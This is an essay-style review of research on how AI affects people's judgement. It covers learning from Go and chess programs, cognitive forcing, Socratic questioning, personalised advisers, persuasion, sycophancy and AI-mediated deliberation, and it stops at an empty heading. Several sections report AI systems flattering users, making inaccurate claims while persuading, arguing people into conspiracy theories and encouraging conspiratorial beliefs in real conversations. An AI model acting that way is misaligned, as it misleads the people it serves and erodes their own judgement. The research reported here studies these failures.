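Expert board game players have studied with superhuman programs for years but compete without them, so their games show what they can do alone. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was. Players began to make significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier new moves.

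Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the openings the programs played most often. In an account of the study, the essayist Henrik Karlsson attributes about 40 per cent of it to moves that players could have memorised. The other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were still better than the players' earlier moves. He also notes that play improved most after an open-source program let players explore its evaluations of alternative moves. They could not do this with the published games of AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

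The study suggests that many players learned to judge positions better, but it had no comparison group. A program also did the scoring, so any player who came to agree with it more would automatically count as improved. This is a small problem in Go, where the programs beat everyone, but it would be a serious one in politics or ethics, where agreeing more with an AI is not evidence of better judgement.

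Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters chess ideas that no person knew. They searched inside AlphaZero for patterns that guided its play but did not appear in human games, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns and then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on new puzzles based on the same patterns.

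The grandmasters can't have copied the moves, because the positions were new to them. But an answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so they may have learned to predict what it would play without fully understanding why. With only four participants and no one who practised without the solutions, the improvement might also have come from practice. Go professionals and chess grandmasters are also unusual learners, because they bring years of knowledge to the program's suggestions. A player who had only copied those suggestions would be lost as soon as an opponent did something unexpected.

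### Making people think before they accept

Designers have tried to build some thinking into ordinary use of AI, since most people who consult one are not studying for an exam or a tournament. They call features that interrupt quick acceptance of advice "cognitive forcing". In the best-known test, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people how to change a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to answer before they saw its advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

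People followed wrong advice less often with cognitive forcing designs than when the AI immediately gave its recommendation and an explanation. They also liked these designs less, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most. The designs mainly helped people with a high need for cognition. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were already better at resisting a faulty chatbot, so cognitive forcing may give the least help to the people who need it most.

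Buçinca and colleagues measured how well people used advice while they had it. Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) tested what people learned about nutrition from a similar task. People who received a recommendation with an explanation made better choices at the time but learned nothing measurable. Those who received only the explanation, and had to work out the choice themselves, also made better choices and learned from the task. An AI can therefore supply the relevant facts and let users work out the choice themselves, as long as they are able to.

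In a study by Harsh Kumar and colleagues, adults given maths problems learned more from explanations written by GPT-4 than from seeing only the correct answers. Those who tried the problem first learned the most, but people who read the explanation first also learned something, which fits the older finding about worked solutions.

Another approach is to turn the AI's explanation into a question. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people whether statements on divisive subjects followed logically from the reasons given for them. Suppose the statement is that a new park caused a rise in crime, and the reason given is that crime rose after the park opened. With an ordinary explanation, the AI would say that one event following another does not prove a cause. With a question, it would ask whether, if crime rose after the park opened, the park must be the cause. People judged the logic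 more accurately with questions than with explanations or no help. But the AI had already found the weak point for them, so the experiment does not show that they would find such flaws on their own.

Companies have put some of these ideas into chatbots. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions, gives hints in stages and checks what the user has understood. Google and Anthropic offer similar modes. OpenAI's mode began as written instructions to the model, much like the Turkish tutor, but users can turn it off, so a student facing a deadline can get the answer with one click. The people who leave it on will tend to be those who wanted to learn anyway, so comparing them with other users would make the mode look more effective than it is.

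Even an instructor who controls the tool may struggle to stop it from giving answers. One of the professors interviewed by Li and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions several times, but it "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". People don't always dislike tools that withhold answers, though. Students in the classes with instructors' tools were about as satisfied with their courses as other students, and one praised a tool for giving hints instead of answers. Unlike someone choosing a meal, who may just want to eat, these students had enrolled to learn.

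### Who sets the pace

Cognitive forcing works by taking some control away from the user. In the *Reflective Computing* survey of interactive systems, Akhtar does not count this as support for reflection. On this view, slowing down is valuable only when people choose it, but here the designer imposes the pause, usually to get a more accurate answer.

Akhtar scored each system from 0 to 14 on seven qualities, such as whether users control the pace, whether they decide for themselves what an experience means, and whether the system protects idle moments. The 12 systems for working or deciding with AI averaged 3.9, the second lowest of 11 groups and just above persuasive technology at 3.8. Eight of the 12 scored zero on letting users decide what an experience means, typically because they gave verdicts or recommendations. Objects designed for slow use, such as a device that occasionally plays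 a song from its owner's past, averaged 8.8.

Systems that let people set the pace also scored higher on the other qualities. This held after controlling for the kind of system and its physical form, but it is only an association, and the designs were hand-picked. Two people scoring the same systems agreed on who set the pace only 62 per cent of the time before they settled their differences. Akhtar scored only the designs, so a system could do well on all seven qualities even if its owners hardly reflected.

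In Buçinca's experiment, participants disliked the pauses that did most to reduce their mistakes, and many would presumably have skipped them, so letting users set the pace is not a complete solution. A reasonable compromise is to let people choose the rule in advance. A user could tell an AI on Sunday to ask for their own view first whenever they consult it about money, and could change that rule the following Sunday. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

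### Practising a decision

Nearly all of these trials used questions with right answers, which left much of reflective capacity untested. An exception is *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026), which asked 270 secondary school pupils how a community should respond to climate change. The pupils had to define the problem, gather evidence, consider who would be affected, think of options, compare them, plan how to carry one out and say how they would monitor it. Each step earned 1 to 4 points.

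A third of the pupils worked through the problem with an AI that asked for evidence, raised objections and mentioned people they had overlooked, but would not make the decision for them. Another third did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help. The rest had ordinary lessons on the same material. Everyone completed worksheets before and after.

| | Average score before (7–28) | Average score after | Gain |
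|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with questioning AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

Pupils who investigated with AI gained 3.4 points more than those in ordinary lessons. Pupils who investigated without AI made about 60 per cent of that extra gain, so that share can be attributed to the investigation itself. The AI helped most with planning and monitoring, where pupils had started weakest. Unlike a printed sheet, it can respond when a pupil gives a vague answer to a question such as how the town would know whether its plan was working.

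Pupils who checked the AI's claims against their sources more often also improved more. Keen pupils probably check more and improve more anyway, so this does not show that checking caused the improvement. The AI group had also received a short lesson on how to check claims and why a fluent answer may be wrong, which may have helped them whether or not they used the AI.

Other features of the study give stronger reasons for caution. Gousopoulos assigned pupils by whole class, but the analysis treated them as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. None of the 1,890 scores for individual steps dropped from the first worksheet to the second. When scores depend on a marker's judgement, chance alone should lower a few, so the markers may have known which worksheets came later. Gousopoulos also did not report a later test of whether pupils still asked these questions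 when neither an AI nor a worksheet prompted them.

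## Whether a change of mind is still one's own

An AI that questions a pupil's plan for a town may change the pupil's mind about what the town should do. The new view can still be the pupil's own even though the idea came from outside, since people get most of their beliefs from parents, teachers and books. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus defines autonomy as ownership of one's judgements about what is true and what to do, and asks how an AI could change those judgements without taking away that ownership.

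### Nudges on the scale of AI

Koralus starts from a dilemma. People now face more and harder decisions, and AI will probably add to them. Someone who refuses AI's help may choose badly, fall behind people who accept it and lose faith in their ability to run their own life. This is a loss of agency, the capacity to act effectively on one's aims. In what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life", someone who lets AI frame every choice may act very effectively but lose autonomy, because their priorities came from the software.

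One apparent solution is to have AI steer people gently towards what is good for them and let them refuse. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein named this approach "nudging" in 2008. A nudge changes what people choose without removing any option. For example, an employer may enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* summarises Sunstein's more recent case for AI "Choice Engines". An AI may identify people's biases and gaps in information better than they do, so it could correct for these and still let people opt out.

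Sunstein also considers nudges inevitable because a pension form, for example, must either have a default or force people to answer. Koralus replies that people make many choices the same way however the options are worded, and that a setting nobody designed differs from one built to produce a result. He also cites a 2022 analysis that, after correcting for publication bias, found no evidence that nudges work. If that is right, ordinary nudges hardly threaten autonomy, so his argument depends on what AI adds.

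AI would make nudges harder to challenge. People can argue about a warning that appears on every bottle of cola, but if an AI shows each shopper something different, they have no shared experience to complain about. AI could also steer almost any decision, whereas a pension form steers only one. Koralus thinks people partly discover what they value by making decisions. Constant steering might therefore change the standards by which they judge it, and even whether they want to keep using the AI.

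His main objection concerns learning. Most prices and the conclusions of science as a whole come from many people acting on what they know, seeing what happens and adjusting. In this way they correct mistakes that no planner noticed. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a pension based on their final salary, so it made sense not to think about it. When that changed, not thinking became costly. Enrolling everyone in an index fund, which tracks the whole market, deals with that problem but leaves people no better prepared for the next change. Koralus would therefore judge a default partly by whether it leaves people able to adapt.

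His argument fits pensions poorly. People learn from decisions when they soon see the results and can try again, but a saver who chooses badly at 25 may not find out until 65. For pensions, a good default that is easy to opt out of seems right. His argument is more convincing for choices that people make often, such as what to read or how to spend an evening.

### A judgement that survives further questions

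Koralus finds his alternative in Socrates. Rhetoric changes people's views for some purpose, whether or not the new view is true. Philosophical questions can change people's views in a way they accept by their own standards. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. A teacher describes a man who looks at his watch at noon and sees that it shows noon, not realising it has stopped. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most people conclude that he doesn't know the time, and they give up the definition. The change is their own because they judged the case themselves, and the teacher only supplied it.

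The aim of such questioning is what Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after taking seriously any further questions from an appropriate range.

Suppose Marta's 13-year-old dog, Bess, has a tumour, and a vet offers to operate for £6,000. An AI helps Marta think it over.

| Question | Marta's answer | Operate on Bess? |
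|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Yes |
| Can she afford it? | Yes, from savings | Yes |
| How likely is it to work? | Six dogs in ten live another year | Yes |
| What would recovery be like for Bess? | Six weeks in a crate, which she would hate | No |
| Would Marta still refuse if it were free? | Yes | No |
| Would she refuse for a two-year-old dog? | No, because a young dog would have years to enjoy | No |
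| Will she feel guilty? | For a while, but she would still think it right | No |

Marta's first judgement was not in equilibrium, because she changed it when asked a fair question. She had wanted the operation mainly because she couldn't face losing Bess. She has kept her second judgement through three more questions, so it is more likely to be in equilibrium, though nobody could test it against every question. On Koralus's account, it doesn't matter that the AI asked about the recovery, as long as the question helped her reach a judgement she would keep.

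Some questions fall outside the appropriate range. Scientists need not rule out a demon that fakes their data, and people enjoying dinner with friends need not ask whether there is better company elsewhere. It is harder to say whether Marta must consider how many strangers £6,000 could help. Koralus leaves this to communities of truth-seekers, who gradually learn which questions matter and build up what he calls an "inquiry complex". A group devoted to effective charity would insist that she ask, but most dog owners would not. So whether Marta's judgement passes depends partly on whose questions she accepts.

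Koralus wants AI to work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions without pushing them to a conclusion. Users would control the system, keep their conversations private and choose the communities whose questions it draws on.

### Steering, fatigue and stable mistakes

An AI can still steer people by choosing what to ask. An animal hospital's AI might ask Marta whether she could forgive herself for not trying, while an insurer's might ask only about the crate. Both questions are reasonable. Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate. In his example, a hurried customer would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, but the delivery app asks whether they have seen what is most popular today. They order that instead for fear of missing out, a motive that wouldn't survive reflection. He concludes that the AI must itself seek the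 truth and aim to help its user reach equilibrium.

Users can't inspect an AI's aims, but they can test its influence. Marta could discuss her decision with a friend or a rival AI and see whether she still agrees with it after their questions too. This works less well if both AIs learned from the same data and leave out the same things. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that a Socratic AI could ever be completely neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks.

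Endless questioning would also exhaust people, since ten relevant questions can form 1,024 possible sets and twenty can form more than a million. Koralus therefore asks people to seek equilibrium only "weakly", by responding to good questions when they come up and otherwise arranging their lives so that the easy choice is usually one they would stand by. For example, someone who has stocked the fridge with care can eat what is in it without much thought.

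That concession creates a problem, because a judgement can be in equilibrium even if the person has never considered any question about it. Someone who copied an AI's answer without reading it might therefore own it by luck. Koralus's standard tests whether a judgement suits the person who holds it, not how much thinking they did, so it can't replace a measure of reflective capacity.

A judgement can also be stable and wrong. If the vet has misread the scan and Bess needs only a minor operation, Marta may stand by her refusal after every question she can answer and still be mistaken. Koralus allows for this, since his tutor and student can both reach equilibrium and still disagree. A harder case is someone who believes that their neighbours are spying on them and treats every objection as further proof. Koralus would want this person to face a wide range of questions, presumably including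 what would count as evidence against the belief. But he also lets users choose their communities, and this person could choose one where nobody asks such questions.

### An adviser that knows its user

Lang proposes an AI adviser that learns one person's values. It would build a model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, then give advice that narrows the gap between the two. If an aspiring vegetarian wants to accept a host's meat dish, the adviser has to work out whether the user's values have changed or the user is merely tempted. Lang's safeguard is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user must give each other reasons. The adviser can ask for a better explanation of a sudden, drastic change than of a small one, but it can't overrule the user.

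The philosopher Matthieu Queloz replied in the same journal, *Philosophy & Technology*, with *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (Queloz, 2025). He draws on Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of achieving the greatest good. Queloz argues that a right to answer back does not make the user an equal, because the adviser can always reply that the user felt differently on "132 prior occasions". Ruth, the physiotherapist deciding whether to leave Leeds, would face this problem if she disputed what an AI had inferred from three years of her messages.

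*Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2026) answers that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If 30 friends and relatives remembered the same pattern, or if Ruth found it in her own diary, she would be right to take it seriously. This is fair if the evidence is representative. But the adviser chooses which occasions to cite, and the 132 it cites may be a small share of several thousand. Friends can contradict one another, and Ruth can read her diary from beginning to end. She would need a similar way to search the adviser's record for herself.

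Even a complete record would show only what she used to want. Queloz argued against personalisation in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), and Lang quotes his objection that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang agrees that the decision belongs to the user and believes that co-reasoning leaves it to them.

Queloz also fears that companies or governments would use such advisers to manipulate people. Lang replies that a properly personalised adviser would take in information only from its user. Outsiders could then influence it only through its basic assumptions about logic, evidence and how values change. Lang admits that it would be difficult to verify that a real product works this way, and does not explain how anyone could do so.

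Queloz's last worry is that personal advice turns political problems into private ones. Suppose 40 tenants have damp flats and the same negligent landlord. Each tenant's adviser might help with asthma, sleep and patience without suggesting that the tenants act together. Lang answers that this depends on the tenants' values, because an adviser would support political action by someone who cared about it. But an adviser that learns only from its own user, a restriction that keeps manipulators out, would have no information about the other 39 flats unless the tenant mentioned them.

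Queloz wants advisers to put freedom from domination first, to follow norms that the public can challenge, and to recognise civic burdens that personalisation cannot remove. Lang largely accepts the first two demands but resists the third, because an adviser that pressed a belief in such burdens on its user would no longer be personalised.

### When AI supplies the facts

Koralus thinks there are early signs that AI can change minds without undermining autonomy, and cites a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues. In experiments with 2,190 Americans, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later.

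When talking with an AI weakens someone's belief in a conspiracy theory, facts seem to explain most of the change. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) linked larger falls in belief to factual argument rather than rapport, storytelling or empathy. An AI can find evidence against almost any theory a person names, which no human debunker could do. Deference to machines is unlikely to explain the change. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when people took the AI for a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots had this effect despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it.

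*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that AI conversations also weakened belief in new conspiracy theories, including some about the assassination of Charlie Kirk. But the Kirk conversations did not make people less inclined to see a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting. A month afterwards, their belief in other popular theories was 3.3 points lower, a barely significant difference that shrank to 2.3 points and lost significance after the researchers adjusted for who had returned. The AI had weakened a particular belief but had done little, if anything, to improve people's judgement in general.

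In the debunking experiments, researchers also chose the conclusion in advance. On Koralus's definition, this makes the AI's task rhetoric, even if everything it wrote was true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested persuasion in both directions. People named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could talk people into a theory as well as out of one. Afterwards, the researchers told participants when the AI had deceived them, and had it correct its false claims in a second conversation. A belief that rests on such claims fails Koralus's test, because the person would drop it on learning that the claims were false. But people could not easily tell during the first conversation which kind of AI they had.

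People discount an AI they think is partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT's attempts to correct misconceptions about economics were less persuasive when people perceived it as biased. This distrust is only a crude defence, since it can also protect a mistaken belief from a good argument.

### Persuasion by volume

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most effective of eight strategies was to present many facts and much evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. After a month, between 36 and 42 per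 cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring about personalised nudges, but it doesn't test Koralus's main fear. The researchers varied how the AI argued, whereas a nudging AI would also control which options people saw.

More persuasive AI was usually less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, an AI fact-checker judged 62 per cent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

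The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use invented information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. An honest AI could therefore be very persuasive too, but its honesty would not make it easy to question. At 22 claims in nine minutes, a new one arrives about every 25 seconds, which leaves little time to ask whether the last one was true or what the AI had left out.

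### When AI agrees too readily

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes it less accurate. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them on average. In the version of the paper published in *Science* in March 2026, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

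In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that did not automatically take their side. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again.

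The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why people were less willing to make amends. In Koralus's terms, the AI left out a question that might have changed their minds. Someone who had quarrelled with a sister could leave such a conversation surer of being right without having considered how she saw it.

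This experiment compared two AIs and had no group without an AI, so part of the difference may come from the less agreeable AI making people doubt themselves. It also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. The conflicts were fairly minor because the researchers wanted to avoid distressing anyone.

### Real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that might disempower users because they could distort what users believed, how they judged right and wrong, or how they acted. The study gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the land is only scrub, press them to rank economic needs above wildlife, or write a public comment that misstates their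 view.

Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude agreed sycophantically, and seldom because it invented facts outright.

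Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, then regretted it and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They rejected these actions as soon as they began to question them. Other users adopted elaborate conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement and acted on them, for example by ending relationships, and most of them expressed no regret. Users gave a thumbs-up to the second kind of conversation more often than average, and to the first kind much less often. Regret can therefore be a sign that an action was not a person's own, but it is a poor guide to false beliefs, because people may be glad to have them.

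Claude models classified the conversations and sometimes made mistakes. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what users did next. About one conversation in 2,000 showed signs that the user's beliefs had actually become distorted, and about one in 5,600 showed signs of distorted actions. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never go back to tell it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, and the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed.

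Repeated conversations of this sort can lead to belief offloading, in which a person relies on an AI both to form beliefs and to keep defending them. Cognitive surrender may involve only a single answer, whereas someone who offloads a belief goes back to the AI for a reply whenever a friend raises an objection. The belief may then survive every question, but only because the AI supplies the answers. Koralus requires a judgement to hold up by the person's own standards, and a belief defended this way doesn't seem to meet that requirement. Defending a belief with or without the AI is similar to assisted or unaided performance, and one way to check whether a person can do it alone is to discuss the belief with the phone in another room.

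### Facts, flattery and questions

Marta's decision shows how Koralus's standard applies to each kind of help. Suppose she still wants the operation and hasn't yet thought about Bess's recovery.

One AI tells Marta, correctly, that Bess would have to spend six weeks in a crate, and Marta changes her mind. Her new decision can meet the standard, because she decides for herself how much the fact matters. But suppose the AI left out that most old dogs sleep through the first month, a fact that would have changed her mind back. Her refusal would then fail the standard, even though everything the AI told her was true.

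A second AI tells Marta that she is a devoted owner and should trust her heart. She becomes surer that she wants the operation, but she has no new reason for it, and a question about the crate would still overturn her judgement. The flattery therefore fails the standard, and it might also do lasting harm by making her less willing to listen when someone does ask about the crate.

A third AI asks what the weeks after the operation would be like for Bess. Marta phones the vet, pictures Bess in the crate and decides against the operation. This case meets the standard most clearly, because Marta both finds the answer and decides what it means. But it meets the standard only if the AI asked fairly. If the obvious next question was whether the vet could shorten the recovery, and the AI didn't ask because an insurer had built it, then asking only the first question did the same damage as giving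 Marta a selective fact.

None of these experiments directly tested whether the changes of mind met Koralus's standard. To do that, researchers could wait a few weeks, then ask people the best questions the AI had left out and see how many kept their new view.

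## AI in public deliberation

Marta made up her mind about her dog's operation by answering an AI's questions, but people also change their minds by arguing with one another. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument. On their theory, people reason to persuade others and to decide whether to be persuaded themselves, so they are lazy and biased when looking for reasons to support their own view and much more demanding when judging someone else's.

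In a 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, people solved logic problems and explained their answers. Later the researchers showed them one of their own answers, with its explanation, as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who did not recognize the answer as their own rejected the explanation, and they were more likely to reject it if the answer was wrong.

Groups solve some reasoning problems better than individuals do. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9 per cent of students solved a puzzle of this kind alone, while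 75 per cent of groups did. One member who sees why the 7 matters can usually convince the rest. Political questions rarely have answers that can be demonstrated this clearly, so groups may gain less from discussing them.

Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected people, typically 50 to 200, to hear evidence, discuss it in small groups and agree on recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events. Some supporters value assemblies for their well-reasoned recommendations, and others for giving a voice to people politicians seldom hear. Chwalisz and colleagues stress a third purpose: exercising abilities such as self-reflection, listening and working through conflict. They would judge an AI tool by whether people keep these abilities when the tool is gone.

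Many researchers hope that AI can ease the conflict between equality, participation and deliberation, which the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. For example, an assembly gives its members an equal voice and time to think but leaves out almost everyone else, while a referendum includes everyone but doesn't require anyone to deliberate.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind named its tool for finding agreement after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, including those whose answers helped to train it. In a typical session, five people considered three questions in about an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.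 They never spoke to each other. For each question:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafted 16 statements that tried to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined these predicted rankings in a simulated election. Its voting method picks any draft that would beat each of the others one to one, and near-identical drafts do not split the vote.
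5. People saw several drafts that had won such elections, ranked them, and wrote criticisms of the group's favourite.
6. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements. People ranked these too, then chose between the first favourite and the revised one.

In 75 groups, a sixth member acted as mediator and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement to the machine's. This comparison had no critique round. People preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over mediators who had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

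Critiques did help. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so a further experiment compared revisions that used people's criticisms with new statements written without them. People ranked the revisions higher.

Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement on a question as the percentage-point gap between the two sides. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the proportion that agreed unanimously rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

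The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly in spring 2023 with 200 people representative of the UK population. It met for three weekly one-hour sessions and left out the usual expert testimony. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
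| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Everyone in the assembly used the machine, so the results can't show how far opinion would have moved after an ordinary discussion.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Several later projects use AI to prepare or support a conversation between people. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy by text in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with an AI that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

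Talking to the AI led to better discussions, as measured by scores for giving reasons, showing respect and seeking consensus. About 62 per cent of the groups that had talked to the AI scored above the median group that had watched the video. The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing alone brought no detectable improvement, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict.

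The same language model asked the questions and scored the discussions, so people who had just talked to it may have picked up a style that it scores highly. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and human judgement, but the human check covered only 108 messages.

AI can also moderate group discussions. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, in which software ran video discussions among groups of eight to ten people. The software managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had not volunteered to speak, and intervened when someone was uncivil. Human moderators ran the sessions with experts.

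A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages, using AI summaries that a facilitator reviewed before members received them in their own language. In some assemblies in Japan, members hear an expert, answer an AI's questions, and then look at everyone's answers together before they talk. Chwalisz and colleagues quote one of the tool's developers, Shutaro Aoyama, who fears it could become "ventriloquism with good UX", presenting the software's output to people as if it were their own thinking.

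The London borough of Camden is trying to combine wide participation with deeper discussion. More than 1,200 residents answered a question about adult social care, and 41 of them, randomly selected to reflect the borough, discussed it in three online sessions. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that participants bonded, but that several wanted to see each other during the audio-only parts. Local trials like this one show that the tools are workable, but without comparison groups they cannot show that AI improved anyone's judgement. A Finnish experiment with about 400 students, described in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, has a more informative design. The researchers separately varied whether AI helped people learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their views.

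A more radical proposal is to have AI agents deliberate for people. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the bottleneck, because participants must still read, write and come back. Chwalisz and colleagues object that people represented by agents practise none of the abilities that assemblies are meant to build. *Agora* (2026) instead presents a tool that teaches people to find consensus themselves.

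### Agreement without persuasion

Members of a group could all endorse the Habermas Machine's statement without persuading one another of anything. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around that goal. Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that the process counts as deliberation, since nobody has to face a person who disagrees.

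In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the designers reply that common ground means what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if they don't deeply believe it. A statement can also record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Participants often said they had learned about other people's views, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. Writing privately may also make people more candid. The designers grant that the process may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person.

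The best evidence on this objection comes from 75 groups who rated each other's written opinions without a mediator. Their agreement did not increase, so something about the mediated process, probably the compromise statement, seems to have increased agreement in the other groups. But people in the unmediated groups could not question or answer each other either. None of the experiments compared the machine with five people talking for an hour, which is the comparison needed to test Mercier and Sperber's theory. A good compromise may be enough for tenants who only need to agree on a letter to their landlord, but an assembly that is also supposed to improve its members' reasoning needs them to argue.

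### Who words the compromise

A group might accept any of several statements, and the choice between them can matter. Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing the road outside a school. They might all accept either closing it at school hours unless a trial shows serious delays, or keeping it open unless a trial shows serious danger. If the trial is inconclusive, the road closes at school hours under the first statement but stays open under the second.

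*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that when several popular families of language models draft or improve texts on contested topics, they tilt them in consistent directions. In its simulations, a social network could amplify these tilts and shift overall opinion. The paper also examined a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. Grok's explanations of posts about abortion leaned pro-life, which the researchers traced to one part of X's instructions to the model.

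The Habermas Machine's designers looked for a similar effect in their assembly. If slanted statements had caused the changes in opinion, groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side should have moved further towards that side. The researchers found no significant relationship (*P* = 0.15), but the estimate was in the predicted direction, so the test doesn't rule out a modest effect.

### Whether minority views survive

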